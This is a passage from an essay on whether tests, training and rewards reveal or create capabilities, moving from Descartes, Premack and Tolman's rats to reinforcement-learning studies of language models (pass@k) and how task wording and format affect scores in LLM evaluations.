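The starting probability also matters, and Descartes would have started below even odds because he thought that an animal with thoughts would need an immortal soul. If he had started at 1% and thought that a capable species would stay silent with probability 0.1, silence would have lowered his estimate to about 0.1%, and one passed test would then have raised it to only about 2%. Someone with his beliefs could look at the same successful test as More and reasonably remain unconvinced.

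Descartes also stressed that not a single animal speaks, but this may not be much stronger evidence than the silence of one dog. If ten capable animals each had an independent 0.8 chance of staying silent, all ten would do so with probability of about 0.11, and their silence would lower the probability that they can speak from 0.5 to about 0.1. But members of a species probably stay silent for the same reason. If chimpanzees in general have no interest in sharing information, the silence of a thousand chimpanzees is hardly more evidence of incapacity than the silence of one.

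The last column of the table can mislead in a similar way, because it assumes that a capable animal that never speaks is as likely to pass the test as any other capable animal. An animal that is silent because it doesn't care to communicate may not care about the test either. If such animals passed only 30% of the time and *q* were 0.8, a failed test would lower the probability from 0.44 to about 0.37, rather than to the 0.08 in the table. An examiner who ignores inclination would count the same reluctance as evidence of incapacity twice, once when the animal is silent and again when it fails the test.

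### The cost of caution

Anyone who turns these probabilities into a verdict can credit an animal with a capability it lacks (a false positive) or deny it one it has (a false negative). Premack complained that behaviourists were so anxious to avoid false positives that they committed "one false negative after another".

Suppose a researcher replaces the test above with a much stricter one, which only 1% of incapable species and 30% of capable ones pass. With 100 species of each kind, false positives fall from 5 to 1, but false negatives rise from 10 to 70. The behaviourists were right that a pass on the strict test is more convincing. They would be wrong to conclude from a failure that a species was incapable, since most capable species also fail.

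Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse depends on its consequences. A researcher who wrongly announces that an ape has learned a language may lose her reputation, so careful researchers understandably fear false positives. False negatives can do more harm to the animals. Descartes told More that his opinion was less cruel to animals than it was kind to people, because it freed them from any suspicion of crime when they ate or killed animals. If he was wrong about what animals could think and feel, his mistake helped people justify harming them.

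Premack wanted researchers to collect weak evidence instead of waiting for a test that nobody could dispute. He said he learned from his teacher, the philosopher Herbert Feigl, to aim to find out "what's what" without swinging between "nothing but" and "something more". His imaginary marble test for rats would give weak evidence. Suppose that rats with some access to what they know about falling objects are only twice as likely as other rats to give a positive result. One positive result would raise the probability that rats have this access from 0.09 to about 0.17, which would convince nobody. Four would raise it to about 0.62, nearly as high as the single strong test did, provided that the four experiments don't all share the same flaw.

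## Whether rewards, instruction and training reveal a capability or create it

An ape that uses plastic tokens as words after months of lessons may have gained a new capability, or the lessons may have brought out one it already had. At Royaumont, Gregory Bateson suggested that Premack's experiments, which built each task on earlier ones, were teaching the chimpanzees how to learn. Premack replied that human training was mainly "disclosing capacities that are present". He thought the trainer only provides the conditions in which an animal can use the intelligence it already has.

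Several signs suggest that an intervention revealed a capability rather than created it. One is rapid improvement, because new skills usually take time to build. Another is help that contains little information, like the drug that restored the English of Chomsky's imaginary patient without teaching him any. A third is immediate success on cases that the training never covered. No single sign is enough, though. For example, someone who reads the combination of a safe gains the ability to open it within a second.

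One of Premack's lessons shows that training can both reveal and create capabilities. He told Sarah "brown color of chocolate", where the word for "brown" was a piece of plastic she had never seen. When he then told her to take brown, she chose the brown disk from four. The lesson created her understanding of the word, since she could not have linked that piece of plastic to brown beforehand. But no chocolate was in front of her, so she must have remembered its colour, which the lesson didn't teach her. Bateson could still say that earlier training had taught her what to do with such a sentence. Whether training revealed or created a capability therefore depends on which capability one asks about and how much of the earlier training one counts.

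### Rats with a reason to hurry

In 1930, the American psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published an experiment on hungry rats in a maze. According to UCF Pressbooks' *Psych in Real Life*, one group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day onwards. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that each rat made one run a day, so the third group had eaten in the maze only once before their run on day 12. On that run they did as well as the always-fed group, which had eaten there 11 times.

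One meal is unlikely to have taught the late-fed rats the route, because the regularly fed rats needed many meals to reduce their errors to the same level. An extra day in the maze doesn't explain the improvement either. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* reports that the rats that never found food improved only a little in 17 days. The best explanation is that the late-fed rats had learned the layout while wandering without a reward, and had no reason to take the shortest way until day 11.

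This troubled behaviourists because many of them equated learning with a change in behaviour, and Edward Thorndike's law of effect made reward essential to learning (Ormrod, 2008). Tolman argued that an animal can learn without behaving differently, and he called this latent learning. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* credits the experiment with separating what an animal has learned from what it does, 35 years before Chomsky separated competence from performance.

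The rats learned from the meal that the maze now had food at the end, but not where the blind alleys were. On day 10, a rat that had wanted to reach the end quickly could presumably have done so, which is what the conditional analysis requires for an ability.

The experiment gives less support to Premack's view that his chimpanzees' capacities were inborn. Food revealed what the rats knew, but they had learned it during ten days in the maze. A sudden improvement shows that a capability existed just before the reward arrived, but not where it came from.

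### Children who stopped rehearsing

Instruction can take effect as quickly as food. In *Spontaneous and induced verbal rehearsal in a recall task*, Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell (1967) asked young schoolchildren to remember a series of pictures over a short wait. Some of the children whispered the pictures' names to themselves while they waited, and others did not. The researchers then told the others to rehearse the names, and they did so easily and remembered more. When the researchers later let them choose, many stopped rehearsing.

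Psychologists call this a production deficiency, meaning that a child can carry out a strategy but doesn't use it. *Inducing subvocalization in preschool children*, a thesis on even younger children, contrasts it with a mediational deficiency, in which the child says the right words at the right time but gets less help from them than an older child would. An experimenter can tell the two apart by getting the child to rehearse. If recall improves, the child had a production deficiency. In the thesis's experiment, preschoolers who whispered during a period set aside for rehearsal did remember more pictures.

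The children who stopped rehearsing clearly had the capability but little propensity to use it. They had rehearsed successfully a few minutes earlier, so they had not forgotten how. They may have found it tiresome, not noticed that it helped, or not cared how many pictures they remembered.

But it matters which capability we mean. A girl who can repeat words under her breath may still be unable to memorise a list without help, because that depends partly on whether she thinks of rehearsing. If she tries hard to remember the list but only stares at the pictures, she fails despite trying, so on the conditional analysis she can rehearse but cannot memorise the list. A low propensity to take one step can therefore be a lack of capability for the whole task. Premack's claim that competence includes a disposition seems right about such steps, even if it is wrong about the task as a whole. The girl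 need not have any urge to memorise lists, but when she wants to memorise one, she has to be inclined to rehearse.

It also makes the researchers' instruction harder to classify. Telling a child to whisper the names adds almost nothing to her ability to whisper, but it may teach her something new, that whispering is a way to remember. Kramer and Engle (1981) separated these possibilities by varying whether children practised rehearsal and whether they heard an explanation of what it was and when it was useful. They wanted to see what would help the children carry the strategy over to other tasks. If the children needed the explanation as well as the practice, they had been missing some knowledge and not just the habit.

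### Many attempts at one problem

AI researchers have a similar dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models to reason. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. The model gets only a verdict on each attempt and never sees a correct solution from anyone else, so the feedback is closer to Tolman's food than to a lesson. But a program can learn a lot from many verdicts. Go programs that began with no knowledge of good play have used wins and losses to discover strategies that beat the best human players.

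To find out what the training adds, researchers compare the trained model with the base model, which is the same model before this training. A single attempt at each problem would be a poor comparison if the base model can find the solution but seldom does. They therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. This gives the formula that Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, uses for a single problem:

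pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of 100 will usually seem unable to solve it when given a single try, but its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 0.92. Researchers average this chance over all the problems in a test.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and problems that involve pictures. They gave both models in each pair the same prompt, with no worked examples, and took up to 1,024 answers to a problem. The trained models usually won when they had only a few attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually went ahead. The figures for a model called Qwen2.5-7B on 821 mathematics problems that it had not trained on show both trends:

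| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success on a first attempt but slightly reduced the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach and did not teach it to solve new problems.

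Their own results include exceptions to this pattern. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, the base model solved 96.2% within 256 attempts per problem. Models trained with six different methods all solved slightly more, between 96.4% and 97.4%. In one range of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Training that rewards only success could still make a model worse at some problems. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after training it solves them in 90% and 0.1%. The average success rate on a first attempt rises from 11% to about 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, but the trained model has only about a 23% chance of solving B. This could happen if A and B need different methods and training makes the model use A's method nearly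 every time.

Liu proves a version of this idea in a model where training moves probability among a fixed list of strategies. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, any change that improves the average on a first attempt must make some problem harder, because raising one strategy's probability lowers another's. Losses on the hardest problems can then let the base model score higher when *k* is large. Training need not cause such losses if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

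Liu's model can't settle the dispute, although he says it does, because he assumes that the list of strategies is fixed and that training never makes a strategy more effective. The two sides disagree about whether training can add or improve strategies.

### Rare methods and unreliable ones

Yue and colleagues' results suggest that training raised the model's propensity to give right answers and left the range of problems it could solve about the same. But a low *p* can have two different causes. Two models might each solve a problem in one attempt out of ten. The first might rarely try the right method but carry it out perfectly when it does, while the second might always use the right method but make a mistake in nine attempts out of ten. If training raises both to nine successes in ten, it has changed the propensity of the first model and the skill of the second, but their pass@k curves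 would be identical.

Mandelkern distinguished between how likely Ginger is to shoot and how likely she is to score if she does. To apply this distinction to rewards, instruction and training, a researcher has to find out what they change within an attempt.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 120 AIME problems before and after training. The base model solved 10.0% of them on a single attempt, and the trained model solved 19.3%. The trained model began its answers in much the same way each time, with "Alright, I have this problem". Zhang and colleagues therefore made the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest itself. It then solved 13.2%, closing 35% of the gap between the two models.

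"Alright" contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain seems to reveal a capability the model already had. The evidence isn't overwhelming, since the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, but the rise of 3.2 points is larger than that range.

Zhang and colleagues then used the trained model's choice at every point in the answer where the two models disagreed about the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). The models disagreed on only about 4% of tokens, and the base model wrote the rest. The combination solved 18.4% of the problems, about 90% of the way to the trained model's score.

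The 4% figure doesn't measure how much the training taught the model, since a few choices may determine whether it solves a problem. Many of the choices looked trivial, such as a different wording, but some made the model stop to check its work. Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce this with a simple rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, and the base model's score fell to 4.5%. The base model could already write "Wait" and check a sum, but it seems to have lacked the ability to pick the right moments, like a child who can rehearse but doesn't know when rehearsal would help. If the capability to solve hard problems includes good timing, the training improved the capability as well as the inclination to use it.

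Zhang and colleagues agree with Yue and colleagues about range. Their trained model was well ahead up to 64 attempts, but at 256 attempts it solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model solved 61.6%. A combination of the two models did best, at 67.5%, though its lead over the base model could have been due to chance. The trained model's choices can therefore be useful in ways that its own score at 256 attempts doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues also warn that no finite number of attempts shows everything a model could produce.

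Facts are a simpler case than proofs. A reward for correct answers about rivers contains no information about who won a particular election. If a model trained with that reward gets better at questions on unrelated facts, it must already have stored those facts in some form. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports results consistent with this on three sets of factual questions. The trained models did much better than the same models before training when allowed up to 64 attempts, and the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. Its explanation is that training turns stored facts from very unlikely answers into likely ones. This resembles Premack's problem of access more than a lack of inclination, because the model gives an answer on every attempt, even when nearly all its answers are wrong.

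### Lucky answers

With enough attempts, pass@k approaches 1 for any problem on which *p* is above zero, whatever produces the successes. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a pass@16 of 1 − 0.75^16, or about 0.99. A capable model would also succeed at least once in 16 attempts, so one success barely helps an examiner distinguish the two. Similarly, Susie's one bullseye in a thousand throws is very weak evidence that she can play darts.

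Guessing correctly is harder on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A random guess is right once in 1,000, which gives about a 23% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues used 1,024 attempts for these problems, so luck could have produced a good many successes. Models also don't guess every number equally often. A model that has worked out that the answer must be a small even number has done part of the problem, and its guess has a much better chance than one in 1,000 of being right.

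Counting a model's successes is more informative than checking whether it succeeded at least once. Random guessing would yield an average of about 0.25 correct answers in 256 attempts at an AIME problem, so one correct answer is unremarkable, but 20 would be practically impossible by luck. Pass@256 does not capture most of this difference in counts, since a model that succeeds in 2% of attempts and one that succeeds in 90% both score nearly 1.

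Estimates of pass@k still give credit for lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues took *n* answers to each problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of *k* of the *n* answers would include at least one correct answer. If one answer in 1,024 is correct, the estimate for pass@256 is 256/1,024, or 0.25, so a model gets a quarter of the credit for a problem from a single lucky guess.

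Reading the model's reasoning helps because a valid solution is much harder to reach by chance than a correct number. If a solution had ten steps, each with four equally likely choices and only one correct, a random guesser would get them all right about once in a million attempts. Yue and colleagues checked the solutions to problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, where luck was most likely to matter. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The trained model also had 25, and 23 of them passed the same check.

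To remove problems that looked guessable from the 2024 AIME, they first asked the base model for answers without any reasoning and dropped the problems it got right in some attempts but fewer than about 5%. This left 18 of the 30 problems. Of the six remaining problems that the base model rarely solved, excluding one unclear case, it produced at least one correct line of reasoning for five. The trained model did so for four. The base model therefore probably didn't guess most of its rare correct answers, although six problems is a very small sample. Results on programming problems give similar support on a larger scale, since a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

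Correct reasoning doesn't prove a capability either. A model might have reproduced a published solution it had seen. Given enough attempts, it will also eventually produce a valid solution by chance, as random typing would. Yue and colleagues accept this but reply that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts.

Pass@k measures what a model can do together with a perfect checker. Zhang and colleagues gave their base model 16 attempts at each of the 30 problems from 2024. At least one answer was right for 11 problems, but the model's most common answer was right for only five. A user without an answer key would have trouble finding the rare correct answers among the wrong ones. Pass@k was a sensible choice for Yue and colleagues, who wanted to know which solutions were within the model's reach, but one correct answer out of 256 doesn't show that a model can solve the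 problem without the checker.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

The best-known reply is *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues. It argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that its base model fails however often it tries. If so, studies of shorter training stopped too early. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training might eventually put the trained model ahead of its base model, but in their own run, success with 256 attempts fell steadily as training continued. That result covers one method on one set of problems, and Liu and colleagues took particular care to keep long training stable.

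*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why reinforcement learning can be expected to have difficulty with problems that a model almost never solves. A common method scores each attempt against the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, each one is exactly average, and the model learns nothing from the rewards. A group of eight attempts at a problem that the model solves once in 100 tries will include at least one success about 8% of the time. For a problem that it solves once in 10,000 tries, the figure is about 0.08%. Training can still help with such a problem indirectly, if practice on easier ones teaches something that carries over.

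Cai and colleagues overcame the obstacle by supplementing reinforcement learning with a few worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, gave it worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Reinforcement learning without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

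This looks more like creating a capability, since the worked solutions contain methods that a verdict lacks. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. Still, the models given worked solutions saw only about 20 a round, and they did better on problems that those examples didn't cover. Harding and Sharadin would count the small amount of training as indirect evidence that the models already had some of the ability. The examples may have taught a few general methods, or shown the models how to use methods they already had.

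A more detailed reward can also replace a teacher. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that produced a target solution in about 0.5% of attempts. Rewards for the final result alone did not help, but rewards for getting each step right raised the rate to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as a new behaviour. By Yue and colleagues' standard, however, the base model could already do it, because a rate of 0.5% gives about a 72% chance of success in 256 attempts. A second experiment is better evidence that training can create a capability, because the model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from those in its earlier training examples.

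Other work from 2026 gives mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a larger model, Qwen3-14B, gained 2.1 percentage points on a first attempt while its success with 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633. It concludes that reinforcement learning finds essentially no new solvable problems. The drop is weak evidence for that, since it would be a single problem in a test of 30. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model partway through its original training on text. The model improved with 32 attempts as well as with one, and the paper concludes that the effect depends on the order and type of training. But 32 attempts may be too few to settle the matter, since the trained model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment was still well ahead at 64 attempts and had lost its lead by 256.

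### Long tasks

The clearest exception to Yue and colleagues' pattern is in tasks where a model acts, sees the result and acts again. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on four such tasks, including writing programs and querying databases. The trained models stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew.

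Surprisingly, the trained model didn't usually choose better individual actions. When Zhu and colleagues compared both models' next moves in the same situations, the trained model did better in 46.8% of situations in the programming task and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. It was better at recovering from mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong move, the trained model chose the better next action about two-thirds of the time. It went on to finish the game in 51.3% of these cases, against 38.6% for the base model, and the programming task in 38.5%, against 22.9%. This advantage shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when the models had only a few turns.

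Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's actions and complete runs. The base model was nearly as likely to produce the trained model's individual actions as its own, but vastly less likely to produce the trained model's complete runs. Some of that gap means little, because any exact page of text is improbable and two runs can differ in wording while doing the same thing. Even so, a base model may be able to take every step of a long task and still have almost no chance of completing it.

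Imagine a pianist who plays any given bar correctly 90% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she will play a 100-bar piece without an error about once in 38,000 performances. A pianist who gets each bar right 99% of the time will do so in 37% of performances. The weaker pianist can play any single bar, but few people would say that she can play the piece perfectly. If a month of practice made her as good as the stronger pianist, it would be misleading to say that it had only made her more inclined to do what she could already do.

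Yue and colleagues expected that repeated interaction with an environment might give models abilities their base models lack, and Zhu and colleagues' results support this. For short mathematics problems, most of the evidence still suggests that training reveals existing capabilities, at least when the only feedback is whether the final answer is correct. In long tasks, the same kind of reward seems to create a new capability from steps the model could already take. A mistake no longer ends the attempt, so the trained model can finish tasks that the base model would almost never complete.

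## How a test can hide a capability or supply one

Training changes the system being tested, but a test can also raise or lower the score without changing the system. A pianist may play badly at an audition because the stool is too low, or play the right piece only because someone hums the opening first.

### What a false-belief test demands

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells a story that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children in the early 1980s. A boy called Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is at the playground, she moves it to a green one. The children had to say where Maxi would look for it when he came home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know that his mother has moved the chocolate. None of the three- and four-year-olds got this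 right, but 57% of those aged four to six did, and 86% of those aged six to nine.

Small children may fail because they don't yet understand that people can believe something false, but passing also requires other abilities. A child has to follow the story, remember both cupboards, resist pointing to the place where she knows the chocolate is, and understand the question. If she takes "Where will Maxi look?" to mean "Where should Maxi look?", she will point to the green cupboard even if she knows what Maxi believes.

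Psychologists call these extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish them from difficulty. Larger numbers make an addition test more difficult. Turning the sums into stories about shopping adds a task demand, because children now have to read as well as add. A child who reads poorly may fail even though she can add.

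Researchers can check whether one of a test's demands hides a capability by removing that demand. Babies of six to nine months can't talk, but they look towards an object when someone names it, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Some psychologists claim that children under two pass false-belief tests that don't rely on complex language. Others reply that only a test in language can show that a child really understands false belief. If the second group is right, removing the language also removes part of what the test should measure.

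### Fair comparisons between people and machines

In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons of people with machines. According to Hu and Levy (2023) in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, he argued that a fair comparison requires carefully controlling the conditions under which each performs. Suppose a woman sees a photograph for a tenth of a second, while a computer program receives the whole file. If the program names more of the objects in the photograph, it may be better at recognising objects, or it may only have received more visual information. To make the comparison fairer, an experimenter could show her the photograph for longer or give the program a blurred copy.

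Millière and Rathkopf describe an unfair comparison between people and language models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than the models at matching a verb to its noun across nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models something beyond what the task was, but so may the people's training, so Lampinen's comparison was still fairer.

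An experimenter can also give a machine a human limitation. Hu and Levy cite work by Michael Hahn and colleagues, who degraded a language model's record of the words it had already read. The model then processed complicated nested sentences much as people do. This fits Chomsky's view that people struggle with such sentences because of limited memory rather than their knowledge of grammar.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

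The linguist Roni Katzir doubted that language models have any competence beyond their performance. As Hu and Levy understand him, a model always computes the same probabilities from the same text, so its behaviour directly reflects its competence. A person who makes a grammatical slip may correct it after a moment's thought, but Katzir held that extra time does not help a language model.

Hu and Levy replied that researchers can find out what a model has learned about grammar in two ways. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a researcher can check whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". Or the researcher can put the same words in a prompt and ask which word should come next. To answer the prompt correctly, the model also has to interpret the question and report on its own predictions.

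They compared the methods on six models, all now long out of date. Three were versions of Google's Flan-T5, with between 80 million and 3 billion parameters, and three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. One experiment tested predictions of the last word in 384 simple factual sentences and 222 extracts from recent news. Another used 395 pairs of sentences, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". The last two experiments used 735 pairs in which only one sentence was grammatical, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

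Reading a model's probabilities nearly always gave better results than asking it questions. The exceptions were mostly in the experiments on single words, where some models did better with certain prompts. Among the models that scored above chance on grammar, asking them to choose between two sentences worked better than asking about each sentence separately. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned the rule. They suggested that if language models have a competence, it lies in the probabilities, while their answers to questions are performance.

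This reverses the usual practice with people. Chomsky's evidence for a speaker's competence consists largely of judgements about which sentences sound right, but Hu and Levy found that such judgements were a less reliable guide to a model's competence than its probabilities. Probabilities can mislead too. "Child has" is much more common than "child have", so a program that only counted neighbouring words could prefer "Every child has studied" without having learned any grammar. It would have more trouble with the sentence about the keys, because "cabinet is" sounds natural.

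Katzir's claim about time doesn't fit later models. Jiang and Zhai found in their tests with queues of people that even the lowest setting for written reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original questions by 20.6 percentage points. Katzir could reply that the reasoning gives the model a new text to respond to, so its competence for the old text hasn't changed. But a person who works out a nested sentence on paper also responds to new marks on the page, and few would say she has learned a new rule of grammar.

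### Why weaker models lose more

Hu and Frank asked whether task demands affect weaker models more, as they seem to affect younger children more. They tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, from five families released by 2024. For word prediction and grammar, they compared the probabilities a model assigned with its answers to questions, as Hu and Levy had done. For reasoning, they compared having the model write the answer with checking which of several given answers it made most probable. The reasoning problems included completing patterns of digits and answering trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a coat and a chair together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The right answer is $1.50, though $3 is tempting.

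They called the difference in performance between the easier and harder formats the demand gap, and for most tasks measured it in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Suppose a small model gets 80% right when it chooses an answer and 40% when it writes one. Its odds of success fall from 4 to about 0.67, a sixfold drop. If a large model's score falls from 95% to 90%, its odds fall from 19 to 9, about a twofold drop.

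The demand gap was generally smaller in larger models. This trend was statistically significant for digit patterns and word prediction, barely significant for grammar, and not significant for the trick questions. In one model family, Pythia, the gap changed little with size. Hu and Frank also tested ten versions of one model from different points in its training. For digit patterns and word prediction, the easier format revealed an ability earlier than the harder one did. A researcher who used only the harder format might therefore think an ability had appeared suddenly, when the model had only become able to handle that format.

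None of the 13 models had received further training to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that they handled questions badly. The gap between the formats may shrink once a model has practised answering questions. But lack of practice can't fully explain the gap, since five of Hu and Levy's six models had been trained to follow instructions.

The trick questions show that an easier format can also overstate a model's ability. Hu and Frank counted a model as right if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. The small models did this slightly more often than not, but they gave much higher probabilities to other, strange answers. On the coat question, such a model would score a point for giving $1.50 a higher probability than $3, even if it would have written something else when answering freely.

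### What newer models show

Researchers outside a company can't repeat these comparisons on its latest model unless the company lets them see the probabilities. Hu and Levy complained that two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI had removed this access for one of its models. The best recent evidence about probabilities therefore comes from models whose parameters anyone can download.

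Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 such models 192 versions of a story like Maxi's. In half, the main character saw someone move the object and so had a true belief about where it was. In the other half, the character was away and had a false belief. The final sentence said that the character either "thinks" the object is in a certain place or "goes to get" it from there. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the old place and the new one. In other experiments, people have answered the false-belief versions correctly 83% of the time.

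Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, and the wording made a large difference. These are the scores for two sizes of a model called OLMo 2 at the end of its original training on text:

| Model and final sentence | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, "thinks" | 93.8% | 18.8% |
| 13 billion parameters, "goes to get" | 54.2% | 89.6% |
| 32 billion parameters, "thinks" | 97.9% | 35.4% |
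| 32 billion parameters, "goes to get" | 83.3% | 75.0% |

The wording "thinks" gave the 13-billion-parameter model a high score on false-belief stories but hid most of its sensitivity to what the character knew. With "thinks", the model chose the old place in 94% of false-belief stories and 81% of true-belief stories, so whether the character had seen the object move made little difference to its answer. With "goes to get", it chose the old place in 54% of false-belief stories and 10% of true-belief stories, so its answers depended far more on what the character had seen. A researcher who used only false-belief stories with "thinks" would conclude that the model was better at them than most people, and would miss that it usually gave the same answer in true-belief stories.

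Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models pick up this habit from how people use "thinks". If Alex has seen the book move, a speaker will normally say that Alex knows where it is, so "Alex thinks" hints that Alex is wrong. Other researchers have found a similar effect of wording in people. Further training to follow instructions reduced the effect in the models, but training for reasoning made it stronger. The model results all came from reading probabilities, the method Hu and Levy prefer, so a test's wording can affect the results even with that method.

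Older chatbots made a related mistake. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Tomer Ullman, who adapted a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that someone who read the label would expect chocolate. But when Ullman made the bag transparent, the model's answers often failed to account for the fact that the person could see the popcorn.

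Test format also affects how well the strongest recent systems perform, though the harder format is not always the one Hu and Frank would predict. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested leading reasoning models, for which judging a solution was harder than producing one. The models solved at least 94.7% of the problems they were given. They were also good at judging other solutions when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. They did much worse when faulty reasoning led to a right answer, and all of them were poor at noticing missing steps.

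This last result may reflect a real weakness rather than a task demand. A model that looked only at the final answer would judge the reasoning correctly whenever the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. If a test included only such solutions, a model could score well without being able to judge reasoning.

Test formats still change the apparent abilities of models in 2026. It is less clear whether harder formats still penalise weaker models more than stronger ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that wording affected small and large models about equally, whereas other researchers, who tested more models, found that it affected larger models more.

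### Excusing a failure

Millière and Rathkopf criticize AI researchers for questioning a model's successes but taking its failures at face value. They call the second habit "auxiliary oversight" because researchers overlook causes of failure other than a lack of the capability.

Task demands are one such cause. Another is too little computation, as when a student fails to solve a problem in his head but solves it with a pencil. A third is interference, as when a bilingual child fails a vocabulary test because a word from her other language gets in the way. Researchers who examined the internal workings of small networks trained to do arithmetic found that memorised answers could interfere with a general method the network had already learned.

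The charge was already a little too strong when they made it, since Hu, Levy, Frank and Lampinen had all defended models against unfair tests. A model's success also deserves more suspicion than a child's, because the model, unlike a four-year-old, may have been trained on thousands of pages about Wimmer and Perner's experiment. Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked that their exact stories were missing from OLMo 2's training data, but the data probably still included very similar ones. However, this exposure gives us no reason to trust a model's failures as evidence that it lacks the capability.

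Task demands mostly weaken the evidence from failures, while leaked answers mostly weaken the evidence from passes. Take the test from the discussion of Descartes, which passes 90% of capable systems and 5% of the others. If half of all systems are capable, one that fails has about a 10% chance of being capable, and one that passes has a 95% chance. If a task demand makes the test pass only 40% of capable systems, a system that fails has a 39% chance of being capable, but one that passes still has an 89% chance. If the answers have leaked instead, so that half of the incapable systems pass, a system that passes has only a 64% chance of being capable, and one that fails has a 17% chance.

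Someone who can blame any failure on task demands can defend a model against every bad result. If the model fails a question, they can say the wording was confusing. If it fails the reworded question, they can say it needed more time, and if it fails with more time, they can say some other process interfered. Millière and Rathkopf accept that a task demand excuses a failure only if it actually lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capability being tested.

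They apply this to a dispute about letter puzzles, such as what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at these puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code.

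Webb's excuse is a good one because it makes predictions that could turn out false. If counting is the obstacle, a model should do much better when the prompt numbers the letters. It should also do badly on puzzles in the ordinary alphabet that need just as much counting. The numbers should be of little help to a model that can't do even the ordinary puzzles. If they help it a lot, they may be giving away the answer. If the original model still fails with numbered letters, counting wasn't the only problem, and Webb would need a new explanation with new predictions.

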